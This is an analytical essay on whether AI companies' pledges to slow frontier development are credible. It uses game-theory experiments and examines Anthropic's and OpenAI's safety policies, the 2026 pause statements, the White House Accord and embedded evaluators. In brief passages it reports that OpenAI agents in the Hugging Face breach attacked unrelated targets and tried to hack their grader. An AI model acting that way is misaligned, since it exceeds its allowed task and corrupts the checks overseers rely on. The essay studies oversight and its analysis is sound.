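AI developers usually resemble the version of McDaniel's experiment in which pledges failed. The other results are more encouraging. In the version where pledges worked, players who knew they were in a prisoner's dilemma pledged restraint 87 per cent of the time and held back 67 per cent of the time. They kept the same partner for 16 rounds, so they may have been protecting a valuable relationship.

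Companies could also talk about their payoffs directly, for instance by saying how much a delay would cost them. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, studied such reports with 144 students in York. The two players in each pair preferred different options but earned nothing unless they chose the same one. A player's favourite was worth £1 and the other option either 65 or 90 pence, and only that player knew which. Players could press for their favourite by claiming the lower value.

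When only one player reported a value, 81 per cent of reports were true. When both players reported, 78 per cent of reports were true, and both players told the truth in 61 per cent of pairs, about the rate expected if their choices to be honest were independent. When only one player reported, those with the higher value could expect to gain about 10 pence by lying to a partner who trusted them, yet 79 per cent of their reports were true.

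The rate of honesty in the York experiment may not carry over to a stag hunt. When a lie succeeded in York, the liar took a slightly larger share, but the agreement still went ahead and the partner earned 65 or 90 pence. In Aumann's game, a rival who trusts a false pledge gets nothing instead of 7. The York players were also reporting what an option was worth to them, whereas a pledge is about what the speaker will do. Even if four in five pledges were honest, a rival with no other information would believe a pledge with probability 4/5, which is below the critical belief of 7/8.

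### Larger stakes

Ten pence is a small temptation, and honesty declines quickly as the temptation grows. In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, Cox and Stoddard (2018) put students in groups of three and gave each a private hint, correct 80 per cent of the time, about whether a shared project would pay off. Each player told the others whether the hint was good or bad before all three decided whether to contribute a token worth 70 cents. A player with a bad hint could profit by calling it good, because the others would then be more likely to contribute.

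Players reported bad hints truthfully 89 per cent of the time. Cox and Stoddard calculated that exaggerating would have gained a player 14 per cent of a token on average, or about 10 cents. In two other versions the expected gain was 26 and 28 per cent, or 18 to 19 cents, and the extra eight or nine cents was enough to make players significantly less truthful in both.

In two of the three versions, players became less willing to contribute after a group member reported a good hint and then contributed nothing, despite having little reason to doubt the hint. A company that stresses how valuable a slowdown would be while speeding up its own work could arouse similar suspicion.

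Cox and Stoddard also describe an experiment by Uri Gneezy (2005), who found that people lie more when they gain more from it and less when the other person loses more. In the AI industry, a false pledge could bring enormous gains, which would encourage lying, and do enormous harm, which would discourage it. No laboratory can reproduce stakes of that size, and participants in the studies described in this section typically took home about $15 to $25.

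Still, some findings seem more likely than others to carry over to companies. Multiplying all four stag hunt payoffs by a million leaves the critical belief unchanged, so a believed pledge is still worth keeping if *a* is above *b*. But a fixed dislike of lying becomes a million times smaller relative to the money. The part of the laboratory effect that came from people keeping promises at a loss, as they did in the Pittsburgh prisoner's dilemma, would therefore probably shrink.

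### Repeated dealings

Laboratory partners often changed every round, while the leading AI companies have competed with one another for years. Playing repeatedly with the same partner can help players coordinate even without communication. McDaniel reports that, in an experiment by Clark and Sefton (2001), players who knew they would keep the same partner coordinated on the better outcome 60 per cent of the time in the first round, compared with 30 per cent for players who would meet each partner only once.

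Repetition also seems to make talk more useful. In Blume and Ortmann's minimum-effort game, messages had no detectable effect in the first round and helped only as the groups kept playing. McDaniel found that players were more likely to act on a pledge if their partner had told the truth in the previous round. Companies that expect to deal with each other again have a similar reason to keep their word.

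An earlier version of the York study, *Transparency is Overrated* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2017), predicts that people will be even more truthful in long-lived organisations, where they would want a reputation for reliability. It cites a 1997 experiment by Wilson and Sell, which offers little support. According to Duffy and Feltovich, Wilson and Sell found that talk alone or information about past contributions alone reduced contributions to a shared fund, and that the two together only brought them back to the level with neither.

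Repetition can also spread distrust, as it did in some of Burton and colleagues' sessions. Students can recover from one bad round because the next begins a minute later, but AI companies make few comparable decisions and have far more to lose from each. None of these experiments tested repeated play with so few rounds and such heavy losses.

### Organisations instead of individuals

Each participant in these experiments made their own decisions and wrote or chose any messages they sent. In a company, the chief executive who announces a pledge may later have to persuade a board or investors to accept its cost, or may have left by the time the company has to act on it. A rival that trusts the executive still has to judge whether the company will keep the pledge.

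A few findings about individuals suggest that organisations might be less honest. Cabrales and colleagues cite one experiment in which time pressure made people more truthful and another in which people's reluctance to lie faded with experience. Cox and Stoddard found that players who wrote down in advance what they would report after each possible hint were substantially less truthful than those who received a hint and then replied. Companies draft their public statements carefully and often have experienced people review them, so they have plenty of time to consider the advantages of misleading a rival.

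On the other hand, a company may find it harder than an individual to make a false pledge, because many employees may have to keep quiet, and some might refuse to take part or tell the press. Cabrales and colleagues also describe a large analysis by Abeler and others (2019) of earlier experiments, which concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The desire to be seen as honest could be strong for a company whose customers and staff all read its pledge.

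The nearest evidence on how organisations coordinate comes from an experiment by Cooper and Brandts (2025), again as Cabrales and colleagues describe it. People with different preferences had to settle on a common action, and some groups had a manager who could impose one but didn't know which was best. Groups that decided for themselves often failed to coordinate even when they could talk. Managers could improve the outcome because the people reporting to them did not lie too much. A chief executive may be able to coordinate a company in this way, but rival companies have no common manager. None of these studies tested whether a team keeps its pledges more or less faithfully than an individual would.

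### Vague wording

Players in the stag hunt experiments usually announced their plans by choosing one of two options. A company can instead say that it "expects" to slow down or will take "appropriate" precautions, and later argue about what those words meant.

Vague language gives people who dislike lying another way to mislead. Cox and Stoddard describe an experiment by Serra-Garcia and others (2011) in which a leader knew whether a shared project's return was high, intermediate or low, and told a follower about it. When the return was intermediate, leaders had an incentive to call it high and frequently did. When the rules also allowed vaguer messages, leaders with an intermediate return often sent true but less informative ones, such as that the return was either high or intermediate.

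Demichelis and Weibull's reply to Aumann depends on racers having a slight preference for honesty. The reply is weaker for AI pledges because a racer with that preference could still issue a pledge too loose to be false. Loose pledges would also make it harder for rivals to build up a record of kept and broken promises. Such a record made players in the Pittsburgh prisoner's dilemma somewhat more truthful.

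Bracht and Feltovich conclude from earlier research that people cooperate much more in social dilemmas when they can talk face to face with few limits on what they say, while single letters or numbers sent by computer usually do little. In one study they cite, people contributed more to a shared fund when they could use an online chat room than when they could only send numbers, and more still when they met in person. A detailed pledge that executives had discussed with their rivals might therefore work better than ticking a box. A vague pledge in a blog post lacks both the precision of the laboratory messages and the back-and-forth of a conversation. None of the experiments described here compared vague and precise pledges in a stag hunt.

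### Plans already under way

When Charness had senders choose their move before writing their pledges, mutual restraint was far less common than when they wrote the pledges first. AI companies are often closer to the first case, because they may have already bought the computing power for their next model or started training it by the time they promise to slow down.

AI developers have also been racing for years, whereas players in most of the stag hunt experiments could exchange messages from the start. Blume and Ortmann ask whether talk would still help a group that had already played several rounds of the minimum-effort game without it, and leave the question for future research. In the trust game, promises had almost no effect when they were introduced after five rounds in which investing and splitting had both fallen sharply. But partners in that game always did better by breaking a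 promise, so the result may not apply to a stag hunt.

The same experiment shows how easily an observer could overestimate a pledge's effect. In the groups that received no new information, investing and splitting both jumped in the sixth round only because the experimenters had paused and read out instructions for a second part, but investing soon fell again. AI companies might likewise hold back briefly after a round of announcements because the occasion felt like a fresh start, even if none of them believed the others' pledges.

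## What developers' written pledges promise, and how earlier ones were kept

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. We can read a passage from one of these policies as a message to rivals by asking what action the company promises and on what condition, who decides whether the condition is met, whether rivals could detect a breach, and how easily the company can change the text.

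The answers indicate how easily a developer that meant to race could make the same promise. A company that judges for itself whether its pledge's condition has been met can decide that it hasn't. If rivals can't see a breach, they can't hold it against the company. And a company that can rewrite its policy at short notice may never need to break it.

These are the main passages in force in August 2026:

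| Passage | Action | Condition | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical" models | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | None about rivals | Unconditional promise |
| Anthropic, safe competitors | Match or exceed competitors' safety, delaying if necessary | All competitors at the same level can make a strong case for safety | Conditional promise |
| Anthropic, in the lead | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety | No competitor is close behind | Conditional promise |
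| Anthropic, June 2026 statement | "Slow down or temporarily pause" | Other leading developers verifiably do the same | Conditional promise |
| OpenAI, matching clause | Lower its own safeguards | A rival has a comparable system without comparable safeguards | Permission to relax |

No outside body decides whether any of these conditions holds.

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment had no exception for what rivals were doing.

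Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Among its own plans, it still promises unconditionally to maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

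Anthropic's promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. If it has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon build a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it can make the argument too. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

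The threshold for "highly capable" is high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI systems doing AI research have probably helped to double the pace of progress. The appendix offers rivals no promise of delay for models below that level.

Even above it, the pledge leaves a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build highly capable models, and one competitor is careful but the other has weak safeguards. Anthropic has promised no delay in this case, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all safe. Yet this is when the careful competitor would most like to know what Anthropic will do. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that only means it would think about pausing.

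The promise to match safe competitors closely follows a developer's interests in a stag hunt. Like other conditional pledges, it can leave two companies racing while each waits for the other, so it is useful only once someone goes first. A competitor that published convincing evidence of its own safety could then ask Anthropic to match it, but only if every other competitor at that level had done the same.

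The promise for when Anthropic is in the lead doesn't require anyone else to go first. It commits the company to caution when it gives up relatively little by being cautious, since nobody is about to overtake it. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a laggard could end Anthropic's restraint by catching up, or by appearing to.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems make the world dangerous anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and Anthropic must publish what it knows about how its safeguards compare with competitors'.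 This provision is the closest the policy comes to a matching clause, because it lets Anthropic proceed at a level of risk it considers high on the grounds that others are creating much of that risk.

Rivals would notice quickly if Anthropic failed to publish a report, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it had judged the risks honestly. Anthropic can use a model internally before it publishes an analysis. If it decides that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of that decision. The policy requires outside review only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't assess its conclusions. A separate outside check, roughly once a year, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

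Employees may be a better safeguard against a hidden breach. At least 200 of them receive the full risk reports, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. A company that planned to break its pledge would have to hide the plan from these people or rely on them to stay quiet.

Anthropic can easily change the text. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so rivals may get no warning. It revised the policy four times between late February and early July 2026. Most changes were small, and some made the policy stricter, such as one in April that let the Trust demand outside reviews. But a rival planning a year ahead can't assume that the current promises will still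 be in the policy.

### "We expect that we would slow down"

Anthropic's June 2026 statement about pausing is looser than anything in the appendix. "Slow down or temporarily pause" could describe anything from a slightly longer test period to a complete stop. The statement also depends on a way to verify what other developers do, and none exists yet.

In the same essay, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Its own pledge only outlines a trigger and doesn't say what would lift the pause or who would adjudicate. These omissions are understandable because the essay was meant to open a discussion, and Anthropic said it would spend the following months talking to other companies and policymakers about better options. Until those talks produce something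 more definite, a rival has little to hold the company to.

Critics soon suspected other motives. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the essay, after raising money at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Five days after the essay, it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University calls the release inconsistent with the company's appeal and cites an analyst, Holger Mueller, who asked whether Anthropic wanted to slow its competitors to gain room for its own development.

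The release didn't break the pledge, since no other developer had stopped. In that situation, a company waiting for the others and a company with no intention of stopping would both have released the models, so rivals can learn little from the release about whether Anthropic was sincere. Mueller's question is essentially Aumann's objection. The listing gives a racer another reason to make such a statement, because a reputation for safety may please investors even if no competitor believes the statement.

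### OpenAI's halt and its matching clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a much plainer promise. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promises that if a model reaches Critical, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and the promise has no exception for when a rival continues development.

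OpenAI still decides when a model has reached the Critical level and which safeguards are good enough to end the halt. A group of company leaders makes recommendations, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, so rivals knew from the start that the company might change the promise before having to keep it.

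Under the matching clause, later in the same document, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

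OpenAI's shorter public summary mentions only systems that a rival "releases". The full text also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, though it is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm what safeguards a competitor uses on such a model. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

OpenAI says it wants to avoid a race to the bottom, but the requirement to stay stricter than the rival only slows one down. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's score is 8. If a rival released a comparable system with a score of 4, OpenAI could go down to 5. If the rival then dropped to 2, OpenAI could go down to 3. OpenAI's safeguards could keep falling with those of the least careful developer, as long as they stayed slightly above them. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but it is likely to become easier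 to satisfy as the rival makes the world more dangerous, since OpenAI's own safeguards then make less difference.

A matching clause needs a prompt response to deter racing, but OpenAI says only that it "could" respond. It would first have to confirm the facts and announce the change, and it would still have to be more careful than the company it was responding to. Each limit makes sense as a safety measure, but together they give a racer a longer head start and let it keep some of its advantage even after OpenAI responds.

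The requirement to announce any change also helps rivals. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards without announcing it, it would clearly be in breach, whereas a company without such a rule could say it had merely used its discretion. Someone would still have to discover the change, and OpenAI commits to outside testing of its models' capabilities only when it thinks a release warrants it and when suitable testing is available.

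### What a racer would gain from each kind of promise

Any of these statements would help a racer if it persuaded a rival to hold back, but some could cause the racer more trouble later than others.

An unconditional promise is the most awkward kind to break, because the developer can't blame anybody else, so some racers might refuse to make one. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or a racer, and that every honest developer would promise to pause unconditionally but only half of racers would. By the formula used earlier for the value of a pledge, the promise raises the rival's confidence that the developer is honest to two-thirds. That would be just enough in a stag hunt with a critical belief of 2/3, but not in Aumann's game.

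An honest developer may also refuse to make an unconditional promise, because in Aumann's game the promise commits it to its worst outcome if the rival races. If only 60 per cent of honest developers were willing to take that risk, and half of racers still made the promise, the rival's confidence that a promising developer was honest would rise only to about 55 per cent (0.6 divided by 0.6 + 0.5). The lack of an unconditional promise is also weak evidence that a developer plans to race.

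Honest developers in a stag hunt have good reason to prefer a conditional promise, which commits them only to what they would want to do anyway. Racers have reason to prefer it too, because a racer that promises to stop once every competitor has verifiably stopped can keep racing while any competitor's conduct is in doubt, and nobody can accuse it of lying. If every developer of either kind would make the same promise, a rival that thought the two kinds equally likely before hearing it will still think so afterwards.

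A clearer condition would make the promise more informative. A company could name the competitors that have to stop, say what evidence it would accept that they had, and let an outside body decide whether the condition was met. A company intent on racing would then risk having to choose between stopping and openly breaking its word. The main conditional promises in force leave all or most of this to the company's judgment.

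A clause that permits a developer to relax its precautions reassures people less, since it describes when the developer will be less careful. It helps a racer mainly later, when the racer can point to a competitor's behaviour and say that it always reserved the right to respond. But a developer that sincerely wants mutual restraint may publish the same clause to warn competitors that they won't gain much by racing. Rivals can't tell the developer's motive from the clause, and a racer would also want them to heed the warning.

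### "Pacing the Frontier"

In a July 2026 petition titled "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

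They promised nothing on behalf of their employers and didn't ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want one but did want to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party.

Comments that some of them published alongside the statement show how little they had agreed on, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

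The statement is therefore nearly useless for predicting what any company will do next. It may be better evidence about the payoffs. People who know the technology well, some of them senior enough to influence company decisions, told their competitors that they worried about losing control of it. A developer trying to work out whether it is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals could reasonably give that some weight.

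They also asked for tools that would let governments verify and enforce a slowdown. A committed racer should dislike such tools, because they would restrain it along with everyone else, whereas an ordinary pledge relies on rivals' trust. Still, a racer risked very little by signing in July, when nobody had built the tools or knew whether governments would use them. Support for a specific scheme that was about to take effect would be much stronger evidence that a developer is not a committed racer.

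### How the companies treated their earlier promises

Appeals without any commitment behind them have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, called on all AI companies to suspend their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no company paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

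Anthropic's policy of the same year had more effect. In explaining its February revision, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later introduced filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of "race to the top". But the company is assessing its own influence, and its rivals may have had other reasons to act. The measures they copied also required fairly little sacrifice. Anthropic says it could introduce its own version "at reasonable costs", so the example doesn't show that a rival would follow a pledge to give up months of progress.

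Anthropic had some small lapses in the policy's first year. Its page of updates to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) reports four, found in an October 2024 review. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tests named in the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and designed the tests in one area without the safety margin it had promised. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most.

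Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, since outsiders might never have discovered most of them. But it dealt with some of them partly by changing the rules. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the requirement for a fixed safety margin with a looser one, saying that nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence.

A more important test came in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for its most capable models. It had promised to do this once a model came close to being able to help people make certain weapons. It wasn't sure its models had reached that point, but it acted as a precaution. That same month, it narrowed the security standard for those safeguards so that they no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model, arguing that such thefts had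 little bearing on the dangers in question. The company kept a demanding promise when it could have used the uncertainty as an excuse not to, but it changed part of that promise just as it was coming due.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and gave three reasons. The first was that its tests were much less clear than it had expected. For instance, its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and newer models arrived before longer laboratory trials could finish. The second was that the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. The third was that the safeguards needed at the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

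The company could have kept the commitment in name by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Rivals learn more from an open withdrawal than from a promise that the company has quietly made meaningless.

The withdrawal also fits the stag hunt. An unconditional promise to pause puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals race, so a developer that expects them to race has a reason to withdraw it. Anthropic wrote that it hadn't yet had to choose between pausing alone and carrying on, but considered that choice likely enough to prepare for. It withdrew the promise without having broken it, so rivals never learned whether it would have kept it.

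OpenAI's promise to halt came under pressure after its models' July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reported at the time that several outside experts thought the models involved might already be Critical, but that OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it. The promise depends on OpenAI assessing its own models accurately, but the company had underestimated what this model could do and so had not been running its new monitoring on it.

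On August 7, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, and that it was pausing some of the work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building. It had paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release and put its largest training run on hold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also made the new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20 per cent more computing.

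OpenAI's is the clearest case so far of a leading developer slowing down in line with a written promise. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and the company's findings about Astra, both of which concerned its own models. OpenAI acted without waiting for its rivals and gave up time and computing power to do so.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the promise in full. A rival reading "halt further development" might have expected all work on Astra to stop. But OpenAI had promised to halt development only of Critical models, and in August it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. It reached that conclusion on September 1. The breach had also given it strong reasons to be careful even without a written promise, including the risk of another incident and government attention. Its rivals could see that OpenAI was willing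 to slow down after its own models had caused serious trouble, but that is weaker evidence of what it would do if the danger were less obvious and a competitor were about to overtake it.

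## The pledges of autumn 2026 and what the companies did next

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 because of what its own models had done. A month later, the heads of four companies said on the same day that the industry should slow down, and at the end of November Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model. A rival judging these events has to distinguish what each company endorsed, what it promised and what it did.

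### Nine hours in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to it.

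He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He wasn't asking anyone to stop training models. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, though he thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

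Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would first host embedded evaluators, who would report incidents and check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and finally their governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which did not commit it to slowing down. He also called on governments to require the other frontier companies to take that step too.

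The other three replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), posted about an hour after Amodei. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

| Company | What its leader endorsed | What he promised that day |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slower growth in AI capabilities | Embedded evaluators, whatever rivals do |
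| OpenAI | The need to "pace the frontier" | Evaluators with the same kind of access |
| SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay, with details still to settle | Nothing specific |

A racer could have written any of the endorsements. Nobody had defined how much a company had to slow down, so one that continued at full speed could later claim to be pacing itself. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or a racer, and that nine in ten racers would endorse once others had. An endorsement then raises the rival's confidence that the developer is sincere from 50 to about 53 per cent. Musk's post was more surprising than the others because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but it did not commit him to anything.

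Rivals could learn more from Altman's promise. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the evaluators a great idea, said OpenAI would do the same and promised more details soon. Outsiders can find out whether a company has let evaluators in, so a company that made this promise while planning to race would risk being seen to break it. However, the promise was still about access, and a company can give evaluators access and continue to race.

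### David Sacks's dare

That night David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture is when companies get the government to write rules that serve their own interests. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up.

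There was good reason to be suspicious of the pledges, because even a company with no intention of slowing down would have wanted to avoid a government crackdown. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

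Sacks was right that a voluntary slowdown would be evidence of a developer's sincerity, but wrong to treat the lack of one as proof of insincerity. In a stag hunt, even a sincere developer keeps racing if it expects its rivals to race. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that one in five sincere developers would slow down alone, while one in twenty insincere ones would do so for the publicity. A developer that slows down is then 80 per cent likely to be sincere, and one that doesn't is still about 46 per cent likely to be.

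Amodei anticipated the charge, writing in the September essay that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. That doesn't answer the charge, since a company seeking favourable rules would also argue for regulation. His second essay, in November, offered a better reply. In it he set out the rules he wanted for the whole industry and listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards following them, to show that it believed in them.

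A company may also both fear a disaster and prefer rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can. Its rivals need to know whether it will hold back, and they can't infer that from its mixed motives.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit.

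The Accord gave no dates for these. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force in early December.

| Layer | Task | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31; have minimum standards in place by January 31 |
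| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of these and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by January 31 |

None of the Accord's layers limits how fast a company develops its models. A signatory could double its pace and still comply, as long as its controls worked. The Accord therefore covers restraint in the sense of keeping safeguards, but not in the sense of slowing development, which was the main subject of Amodei's essay.

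Mascellino reports that the Accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, and the terms he lists include no penalty for breaking it. A committee of each company's own board is responsible for seeing that the company fixes its problems. Trump called the agreement morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, likewise describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

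Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks had dared the companies to slow down, but he welcomed the Accord even though it didn't ask them to.

A rival learns very little from the signatures. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, a peaceful message is informative only because some states decline to send it. Here all six companies signed, in front of a president who could make trouble for any that refused, so even a company that planned to race had every reason to sign.

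The December dates are more useful because checking whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Day doesn't require interpreting a vague phrase. But the company chooses the auditor, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. An honest company and one intent on racing could both hire a respectable firm in December and receive no unwelcome findings for a year. The companies had also made no promise that could fail before December 31, so in early December none of them had yet kept or broken the dated part of the agreement.

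The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline. It told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Accord itself sets no penalty for missing a date, but companies could have more reason to meet their dates if they expect the government to respond.

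### OpenAI's mixed signals

On the day Brockman signed the Accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more capable, persistent and independent in everyday life, including a new personal assistant. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

Altman also said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". He had already told Fortune, in an interview released on September 12, that the company wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

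Postponing a listing is a real action, and it disappointed investors who had hoped for a huge one. It may also make later restraint easier, since a private company doesn't have to explain each delay to public shareholders. But it doesn't slow the development of any model, and OpenAI could still fund a race with money raised privately. Basu cites a report that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

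The August pause on Astra is better evidence for rivals, because OpenAI lost training time to it. But the pause came before any of the September pledges, so it can't show that OpenAI was keeping one of them. To judge whether OpenAI is keeping its September 12 promise, rivals can look for evaluators with the kind of access Altman described. An auditor that visits a few times a year would satisfy the Accord but fall short of what he promised.

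### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began to carry out its own promise within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

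Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions but can make them remove certain sensitive information. METR can disclose that Anthropic has used this right, and whether important findings depended on the removed information.

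Two reports from November 5 show what these terms mean in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

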